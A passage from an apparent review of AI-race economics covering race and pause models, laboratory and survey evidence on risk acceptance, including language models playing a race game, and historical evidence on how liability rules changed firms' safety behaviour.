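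Suppose the laggard will certainly lose if it waits. An attempt with its best technology has a 40% chance of winning, a 10% chance of disaster and a 50% chance of failing harmlessly, after which it loses. Let the harm to the laggard be 1 from a disaster and e from losing. The expected harm is then 0.1 + 0.5e if it makes the attempt and e if it waits, so it gambles if e is above 0.2. With a 5% chance of winning and the same risk of disaster, it would gamble only if e were above 0.67. A laggard is therefore more dangerous when it strongly wants to avoid losing and its technology has a good chance of winning.

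If such a laggard catches up, the risk can fall, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better. If enmity is lower or the laggard is less capable, it stays out until it catches up, and the risk then rises. So a close race can be safer than an uneven one. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, two bitter rivals that know each other's capabilities take the most risk when they are level. The results differ because a state in the later model can draw level and then wait for safer technology without being sure to lose.

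Like Fudenberg and Koh, Stafford and colleagues find that safer technology can raise total risk. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both wait at first and later use weaker versions. An improvement that cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely. When enmity is high, states may already be using the dangerous versions, and making those safer is more likely to help.

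A leading state can keep a laggard from taking risks by sharing knowledge with it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides would keep the pact without outside enforcement.

### Four outcomes for two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when self-interest would lead two states to stop racing to superintelligence. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose C. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

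A state that "pauses" in this model can still win, so a pause is closer to slow, completely safe development than to a halt. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability relative to a rival that pauses. If both states make the same choice, a frontrunner with a lead of Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where σ measures technological uncertainty.

Let P be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, s the chance that racing is safe (0.85), and B the ratio (1 − s)/σ. A state keeps to a mutual pause if

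C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

and it pauses even against a rival that races if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P − 1

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these thresholds for C.

| | Evenly matched states | Frontrunner, ahead by 0.2 | Laggard, behind by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to a mutual pause | 1.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Pauses even if the rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

If the states are evenly matched, both race when C is below 1.6. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, both racing and both pausing are equilibria, so the result depends on trust. When C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

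The fourth outcome, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, occurs only when there is a gap between them. With a lead of 0.2, it occurs when C is between 1.4 and 3.6. Pausing lowers the frontrunner's chance of winning from 88% to 62%, but also lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%. The laggard accepts that remaining risk because its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. Once C is above 3.6, the laggard pauses too.

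More uncertainty about who will win makes restraint easier. If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 2.2.

The 15% figure is Roussel and colleagues' judgement, based on surveys. They note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale, and in an earlier survey the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. None of these figures measures how much risk racing adds, which is the input the model requires.

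The same number also sets how much speed a state gains by racing. If it were 5% instead of 15%, the thresholds for evenly matched states would be 2.9 and 5.2. At 30%, they would be 0.6 and 21. So a more dangerous race makes a mutual pause easier to keep but pausing alone harder to justify, because the racing rival gains a bigger advantage.

Roussel and colleagues interpret open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that states' estimates of C are rising. These are evidence of concern, but they don't establish whether a government's C is above 1.6. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

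### An agreement that gets harder to police

A mutual pause also has to last, and either state may break it in secret. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) extends the model of three competing labs to a leading country and a follower, and asks how long a pause between them could hold. The AI Futures Project has proposed such a pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040.

The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's discoveries, which close about 11% of the gap each month. It starts six months behind, and 81% of its initial progress comes from those discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

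A leader that slows down alone can use up this time. The common rule for three American labs would cut capability research to 0.06% of their computing power, but with a foreign follower racing, they would lose the lead after about 14 months. To stay ahead, the leader must spend about 0.85% of its computing power on capability research. At that share, a large part of the danger comes from the follower's own systems, so the best constant share is higher, at 2.5%. It lowers the global risk of catastrophe from 80% to 57%.

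A mutual pause with continued safety research lowers the risk much more, to 27% if it lasts one year and 7% if it lasts two. These figures assume that the first country to finish the takeoff period also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, a two-year mutual pause leaves a 79% risk.

Each country would still gain by advancing secretly if the other did not respond. In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Cheating is no better than keeping the pause if the other country has at least a 32% chance of discovering it in time to restart its own programme, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

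Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. At the assumed cost, spending 1.5 would uncover a secret programme after 18 months on average, with a 32% chance of uncovering it within 6.9 months. The agreement can therefore hold only while the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up.

The longer both countries keep the pause, the less time the follower needs to catch up, because their computing power keeps growing. A secret programme needs 12 months to catch up if it starts on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months after two. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9.

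| Terms of the agreement | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Two months needed to restart | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | 13.8 | Never |

With matched safety research, the follower does as much of it as the leader while both comply. Gan assumes that this lowers the risk under a mutual pause from 10% to 6.8%. The pause is then worth more, so the countries are less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring. At half the monitoring cost, the scheduled restart at month 36 sets the limit. After month 31.8, a cheater could no longer catch up before the pause ended.

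When countries are more alike, the follower catches up sooner. A follower six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement could then start at the assumed monitoring cost, but one could if monitoring cost half as much. Growing computing power shortens the time left before the follower catches up, so an agreement that also froze computing power would keep that time from running out, although inspectors would then have to track every new chip.

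Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the dates are much less reliable than the direction of the effect. If the model instead uses the risks from the calibrated scenario, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather let the follower advance than restart. The leader's threat to restart doesn't deter the follower until safety research has made a race more survivable, and cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

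The example also assumes that being overtaken is a serious loss in itself. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes the takeoff period first. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the follower can use its temporary lead.

### If the race has no finish line

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that a lead in AI brings only small and temporary rewards. AI development has no endpoint like the Moon landing that ended the space race. Neither the United States nor China could win for good without conquering or permanently disabling the other.

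Arbel and Tokson also argue that a leader's progress helps its rivals advance. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. Companies can also train a model on a competitor's outputs. Anthropic reported that three Chinese firms had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

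These examples show that methods spread quickly, but a follower that depends on copying can remain behind for as long as the leader keeps advancing, as in Gan's model. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept advantages for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips, because these technologies depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy.

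If they are right that the prize is smaller, the case for restraint gets stronger in most of these models. In Abraham and colleagues' example, cutting the advantage of coming first from $10 trillion to $1 trillion lowers the loss needed for a stable truce from $2 trillion to $200 billion. In Roussel and colleagues' model, evenly matched states would keep to a mutual pause at any C once W fell below 0.39. But both racing would remain an equilibrium unless C were above about 2.8, so each state would still have to trust the other to pause.

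The danger of racing also remains, since firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can race even without a finish line. Leaks can add to the danger. Stafford and colleagues warn that leaks can turn a state too weak to compete into a capable and reckless one, and that a leader that expects to soon lose its advantage has a reason to exploit it quickly.

Gan's result about catch-up time holds even if the race has no finish line, because it follows from how the follower learns. If a short lead is worth little, neither country has much reason to cheat, so his deadline for an agreement matters less.

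The objection is weakest if AI becomes able to improve itself, since a small lead might then grow quickly. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent a lasting advantage, but nobody has shown that these limits would do so. Even if they would, a government that wrongly expects a lasting victory will race as hard as one that is right. Arbel and Tokson warn that its rival may see the extra investment as a threat and invest more too.

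## Experiments and surveys: how people choose, and what risk they say they accept

Race models are based on assumptions about how decision-makers respond to danger and to rivals. Researchers can test some of these assumptions in experiments where people play for small sums of money. Surveys cover the real technology, but respondents face no consequences for their answers, so they may not act on what they say.

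### Races in which players copy success

In evolutionary game theory, players copy others who are doing better rather than working out the best strategy, so strategies that earn more spread through the population. Han and colleagues applied this idea to an AI race, and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes and extends their model. Two players race to complete a fixed number of development steps. Safe development costs money and moves at speed 1, while unsafe development costs nothing extra and moves at a higher speed, s. The first to finish wins a prize, and players who finish together split it. A player who never takes precautions loses everything with probability p.

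If the race is short, the prize matters much more than any income along the way. Two Unsafe players split the prize as two Safe players do, but they finish s times as fast, and each has a probability p of losing everything. Per unit of time, each expects s × (1 − p) times as much as a Safe player in a Safe pair. The players therefore do better as a group by playing Safe if p is above 1 − 1/s.

But an Unsafe player who meets a Safe one takes the whole prize. If half the population uses each strategy, Unsafe players earn more on average when p is below 1 − 1/(3s). When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the two limits are 33% and 78%. If p is between these limits, Unsafe play spreads even though everyone would earn more if everyone played Safe.

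In a long race, income from products matters more than the prize, and customers may refuse to buy from a company they catch ignoring safety. If they catch it half the time, the model's formulas favour Safe play even when there is no risk of disaster. Players would earn more if they all played Unsafe whenever the risk was below 33%, so Cimpeanu and colleagues see a case for encouraging faster development in that range. That conclusion is based only on the players' earnings, and counting harm to anyone else could reverse it.

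In simulations, Cimpeanu and colleagues also find much less Unsafe play when a few companies have many competitors and most have few. A regulator might then need to influence only the best-connected companies. The result is less relevant to a handful of frontier labs that all compete with one another, because Unsafe play in such a network is as common as in the original model.

### An AI race played for two pounds

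In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them anonymously to play a version of this game, with each person acting as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately, with 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

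Only players who won or tied risked losing their earnings from the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing them all, depending on the group. Someone who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk.

In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. The table compares this with what each could expect to earn if both always chose Unsafe. It also gives the share of Unsafe choices among the 338 participants in the main analysis of *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), and the share that the evolutionary model predicts when players reliably copy success.

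| Maximum risk | Expected earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 7 | 2% | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected that participants would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general willingness to gamble would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically, although always playing Unsafe was worth far less at 90%. Each participant had also picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70, and this choice did not predict how they played the race.

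The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first results surprised them. Its higher rate of Unsafe play suggests that people respond when the danger is small enough, but the evidence is weak. The groups played on different dates, and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that adjust for nationality and allow for paired players influencing each other, the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. One caption in the paper reverses the comparison of Unsafe rates, but the averages and regressions agree with the table above.

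Fernández Domingos and Han can fit the evolutionary model to these averages only by assuming that players hardly respond to earnings. At the best-fitting setting, a player who sees another strategy earning 30 units more copies it with a probability of 57%, only slightly above chance. The fit is therefore weak evidence about why people chose as they did.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

The paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, a search for patterns that the researchers had not predicted. The clearest pattern was that players responded to each other, with the odds of an Unsafe choice about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This fits models such as Fudenberg and Koh's, in which one firm's decision to race can lead the other to race. Part of the effect may arise because some pairs were more aggressive than others. In the preregistered regression, which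 allows for such differences, the effect is smaller and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices.

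The rules could produce such a pattern even if nobody feared losing. A player who finishes behind keeps all the income from earlier rounds and faces no risk, so someone with no hope of winning should always choose Unsafe. Like a judgment-proof firm, this player can ignore the possible loss. The rules also reward a very small lead. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds raises expected earnings from 59 units to 99, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

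Every setback in the experiment hurt only the participant who had taken the risk, so the results can't show whether people would endanger others for a prize, which is the central question about the risk externality. If setbacks had taken money from bystanders instead, participants might have been more careful, because most people dislike hurting others, or less careful, because the loss would have fallen on someone else.

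Every participant also had a rival, and the rules of competition were the same in all three groups. Because no group developed alone, the experiment cannot measure how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, but that advice rests more on race models than on their data. Company leaders also differ from the participants in ways that could make their choices more or less safe. They have far more at stake, they can talk to their rivals, and boards and regulators can overrule them.

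### Contests, simulation games and language models

Other laboratory contests have varied the terms of competition. In the experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people often took more risk when it improved their position relative to others, when they were unlikely to win, and when the winner took most of the prize. These findings give some support to the idea that a larger first-mover prize encourages risk-taking, though results also varied with the rules of the contest and with whether people had won or lost before. But few of these contests let players gain speed by accepting a danger that built up over many rounds.

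Simulation games can use more relevant players, such as policy professionals or technical experts, who act as governments and companies in an invented crisis. A facilitator usually decides what follows from their moves. In 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues used such games to study AI races. The games can reveal options and misunderstandings that a formal model omits. They are less useful for measuring how much risk people accept, because researchers can run only a limited number, the facilitator influences the outcome, and the players know that nobody will get hurt.

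Language models can play many more games at little cost, and their choices could matter directly if companies let AI agents make business decisions. Pham and colleagues had seven models play the AI race game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Each model's play also varied less than people's did. The human participants showed all eleven common patterns of play that the researchers found, but every Claude Opus 5 game followed one of two.

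A model can make plausible moves without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but could work out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected earnings 17% of the time. Stronger models may do much better, but they were not part of this test. The wide gap between Claude and Gemini still means that predictions of companies' behaviour based on such games would depend heavily on the choice of model.

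### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these answers with those of an audience at an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's median answer to almost the same question was between 40% and 60%. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, so the choice of respondents can greatly change the result.

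Some researchers object to the survey's questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich points out that some questions assume people will eventually build AI able to do every task. Tim van Erven, who later regretted taking part, complains that the survey asked about extinction without describing how it would happen.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked about a shorter period and more specific dangers. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in three rounds covering 24 kinds of risk. Each expert estimated the severity of the risks within their expertise.

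If governments and companies added no new safety measures, the experts on average estimated a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities and a 21.0% chance from weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance from competition between developers or states at 16.6%, falling to about 7% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. The experts may believe that racing is relatively easy to restrain, although larger risks could also fall by more.

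These figures are much higher than most estimates of extinction because the Delphi study defines catastrophe more broadly, as any event that kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths put the probability at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. A very expensive cyberattack could count as a catastrophe under the Delphi definition, so the study's figures are unsuitable as the extinction risk in a planner model.

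The experts also gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 71%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of calculation, because the risks are probably correlated and the experts did not estimate a combined probability. The result still raises the possibility that experts overestimate each risk when they consider them one at a time.

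The study gives some support to the assumption that much of the harm would fall on outsiders. Experts rated AI users and the public as the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments as the most responsible for prevention. They considered developers moderately vulnerable, mainly through lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. These ratings are experts' expectations and don't measure how the harm from a catastrophe would be divided.

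### Insiders who see a high risk

Some people at AI companies put the risk higher than the median researcher does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that in September 2026 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high". Both estimates exceed the 4.9% risk that Jones's planner would accept for faster growth alone when risk aversion is 2.

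People with similar fears have made different choices. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that the researcher spoke out after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. In the same week, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Christiano as expecting that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment.

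Resigning means giving up a job, so it is stronger evidence of concern than a stated probability. But staying or joining does not prove that someone accepts the risk. An employee may believe the company would continue at the same speed without them, or that they can make its systems safer from inside. A person's estimate of the risk is therefore not enough to predict what they will do.

The forecasters' track record helps only a little in choosing between their estimates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to doubt low estimates of risk that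 depend on slow progress, but it does not show who is better at judging whether a very capable system would be dangerous.

### What the public wants, and at what price

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of US adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded the question differently, which may explain part of that range. In the polls that reported results by party, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans.

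In a survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs. Fear of catastrophe may not be the main reason they wanted a slower pace, since a person who expects to lose their job to AI could reasonably want one even if they thought the chance of extinction was zero.

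Asking people whether AI is moving too fast also leaves out what they would give up if it slowed down. To measure someone's break-even risk, researchers would have to state a benefit of faster AI, such as a 20% higher income or ten more years of life, and then vary the chance of catastrophe until the person refused. The answers would still be hypothetical.

Using a chatbot isn't good evidence that someone accepts the risk of AI. One customer who stops gives up a useful tool and has almost no effect on the danger, much like a firm whose rival will deploy anyway. What people do with AI can therefore seem to contradict what they say about it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 US adults in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least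 somewhat helpful.

Employees of AI companies say their employers face a similar problem. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. According to the statement, every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories' position resembles that of firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model that would hold back only if their rivals did too. But the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, and signing did not commit their companies to giving up any speed or revenue. If a company delayed a model it could already sell, that would be stronger evidence of how much it was willing to give up for safety.

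## What happened when laws changed who pays for the harm

In the break-even model, a firm that has to pay for more of the harm accepts less risk. Economists have tested that prediction by studying oil wells, factories and fuel tanks after laws changed who pays.

### Texas makes oil drillers buy cover

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it to keep it from leaking methane or contaminating groundwater. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) puts the typical cost at $20,000 to $180,000 per well. Many Texas operators could not pay that. Around 2000, a fifth of the state's operators had annual revenue below about $27,000. A firm that went bankrupt could leave its wells for the state to clean up.

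In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond, a promise by an insurer or bank to pay if the operator does not. Insurers considered each operator's finances and safety record when setting the price, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Small firms with a history of violations therefore stood to lose the most from the rule.

Texas phased in the bond requirement between March 2002 and February 2003, requiring each operator to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The regulator had assigned the renewal months and firms could not change them, so Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could compare the output of firms that already had a bond with that of similar firms that did not need one yet.

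The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* shows that 28.3% of the smallest fifth of operators went out of business that year, compared with 16.5% the year before and about 10% in earlier years. Among the largest fifth, the rate rose only from 7.0% to 7.1%. Operators in the smallest four-fifths cut their output by about 5% when the rule began to apply to them. Licence renewals in the three years before and after had no measurable effect, so the renewal itself was not the cause.

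Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Among the smallest three-fifths of operators, 12.8% of the most productive sites changed hands during the year, compared with 3.9% in neighbouring years. The wells that stopped producing were mainly expensive ones whose cost to society may have exceeded their benefit.

Pollution also fell. Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month in total before the rule and about three a month afterwards. The number of abandoned wells per site operated fell by 65%, and violations of water-protection rules fell by 25%. Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably, fell by 69% relative to the amount of drilling.

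The evidence on output is the strongest because it compares firms with and without a bond in the same month. The results on exit and pollution compare Texas before and after the rule, so something else could have changed at the same time. Boomhower found that the state's other new rules for drillers were mostly procedural, and also compared Texas with Louisiana. In that comparison, the rise in exits is slightly larger, but the fall in blowouts shrinks to 51%, with a margin of error from about 5% to nearly 100%. Blowouts are the closest thing in the study to tail risk, but Boomhower could not match them reliably to operators, so the data do not show whether the firms that the rule put under pressure were the ones that had fewer blowouts.

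Boomhower counts violations and blowouts from June 2001, nine months before anyone needed a bond. Firms may have improved early to get a better price from insurers, but the fall could also have begun for another reason.

Some of the improvement came about because the firms with the worst records left, so the result does not mean that each driller became more careful. Society benefits either way, but a rule that works mainly by removing small, careless firms would achieve less in an industry with a few very large ones.

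The bonding rule seems to have changed what firms did, but the bonds covered only a sixth of Texas's cleanup costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports a record backlog of more than 11,000 abandoned wells.

### A ruling that protected parent companies

In 1998, the US Supreme Court made the opposite change, reducing what some companies could lose. The federal Superfund law requires the owner or operator of a toxic site to pay for its cleanup, which costs an average of $43 million for sites on the national priority list. If a subsidiary could not pay, courts in some regions had been willing to make its parent company pay if the parent controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected both tests, so a parent would normally have to pay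 only if it had run the plant itself or abused the corporate form.

Suppose a subsidiary worth $10 million causes a $43 million cleanup. Before the ruling, a parent company in one of those regions might have lost the full $43 million. Afterwards, it would usually lose only its $10 million subsidiary. The ruling changed little in the other regions because courts there had already protected parent companies.

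Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003, using pollution reports from 6,953 parent companies. Where parent companies gained protection, plants released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground. They also made 15–17% fewer production changes aimed at reducing pollution. Output and employment did not change measurably, which suggests that plants saved money on precautions.

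The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries less able to pay their debts. Theory predicts this, because the ruling mattered only if the subsidiary could not pay. Much of the increase also came from subsidiaries whose parents were in financial difficulty. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, so a regional change that affected every factory is unlikely to explain it.

This design separates the effect of liability from a company's general behaviour well because it compares plants that belong to the same parent in the same year. But if a parent sent waste from its other plants to the newly protected ones, the gap between them would widen without any increase in total pollution. The stable output makes that less likely but does not rule it out. The exact percentage is also uncertain, since nearly 85% of the reports for individual chemicals showed no ground pollution.

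These results support Shavell's prediction that firms take less care when they have less to lose. Beard's opposing argument is that a nearly bankrupt firm pays for safety with money that would otherwise go to its victims. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, reply that shareholders would take any spare money out of such a firm as dividends, so every dollar spent on safety would still cost them a dollar.

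### Moving the danger to a smaller firm

A company that faces more liability can take more care or arrange for someone else to be liable. Suppose an old well will earn another $50,000 and then cost $100,000 to plug. A large company that will have to plug the well would lose $50,000 by keeping it. A small company that expects to go bankrupt before it has to plug the well would gain $50,000 by owning it. Both benefit from a sale, and the large company might even pay the small one to take the well.

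*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes a well-known case in which Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two former Allied employees, in 1973. Pesticide dust covered the floor of the plant, and its emissions sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The authorities fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32.

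Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this behaviour across the US economy. They studied dangers such as workplace carcinogens, which cause illness many years after exposure. The possible damages are large, so firms have a strong reason to avoid paying them, and the delay gives them time to do so. Using data on new small firms from 1967 to 1980, Ringleb and Wiggins linked the changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to more small companies entering hazardous industries.

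That pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is indirect. Small firms may have entered those industries for other reasons, and their entry does not show that large companies had given them dangerous work or that more people were hurt. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* concludes that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes under strict liability, although their number did not necessarily grow.

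Alberini and Austin's study also shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. Between 1987 and 1995, the number of US states with strict liability, which makes polluters pay for cleanups even without negligence, rose from 27 to 40. States with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries from chemical spills as comparable states without it, but states that already had many spills were more likely to adopt the rule. When Alberini and Austin account for this, but not for general trends, strict liability appears to halve the number of injuries. However, they predict which states adopted the law partly from past spills, which may also predict later spills directly. The corrected result is therefore plausible but much less secure than the Texas one.

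Shipping companies reacted quickly when Congress prepared to remove the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in 1990. Van ’t Veld and colleagues report that Shell and Elf Aquitaine said they would carry less oil to the United States in their own vessels. A Texas trader offered to take on refiners' liability by owning their oil until it arrived, for a fee of at least 10 cents a barrel. The share of tankers in US trade that belonged to companies with only one ship rose from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991, but most of that period came before the new law.

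More recent data on wells show that the practice may survive a bond requirement. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. Wells with little value left changed hands most often and tended to move to smaller firms. Five years after a sale, idle wells were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells that had stayed with the same operator. Some sales may have been innocent, since a small firm with low costs can keep an old well profitable for longer. Buyers may also have chosen wells that differed in ways the data do not capture.

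A firm can also close before it has to pay for the harm. In *Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation*, Mason and Swanson (1996) show that when a firm faces a large, distant liability, its shareholders may gain by taking the early profits and then liquidating. They expect this mainly in industries where extra capital adds little output and spending on safety achieves little. They also cite the legal scholar Mark Roe, who thought managers of modern corporations would rarely choose to liquidate. A growing company has even less reason to, because it would lose its future profits.

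### When the price depends on the danger

Insurance encourages care when owners who take more risk pay more for it. A private insurer that charges petrol stations more for old tanks gives their owners a reason to replace the tanks before they leak. If a state fund pays for every leak and charges all owners the same, an owner gains nothing by replacing an old tank before it fails.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) studied a state's switch from a public fund to private insurance for underground fuel tanks. The switch reduced leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years, because insurers charged owners less if they closed or replaced tanks that were likely to leak. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents* identifies the state as Michigan and gives an average cleanup cost of about $125,000 per leak.

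Fuel tanks are easy to insure because there are many of them, leaks are frequent, and age and construction help predict which tanks will fail. Pollution from large factories was harder to insure. By 1983 at least a dozen American insurers offered cover for it, and more than 40 had joined a pool to spread the risk, according to *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*. By the end of 1984 the market had collapsed. About eight pollution insurers remained worldwide, and only two covered the plants where a catastrophe was most likely.

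### A limit on liability for nuclear power

When private insurers will not cover a catastrophe, a government that wants the technology can take over part of the loss. The United States did this for nuclear power in 1957, after companies told Congress that they would leave the field unless it limited their liability. Private insurers would provide $60 million of cover per reactor, but a government study that year estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage.

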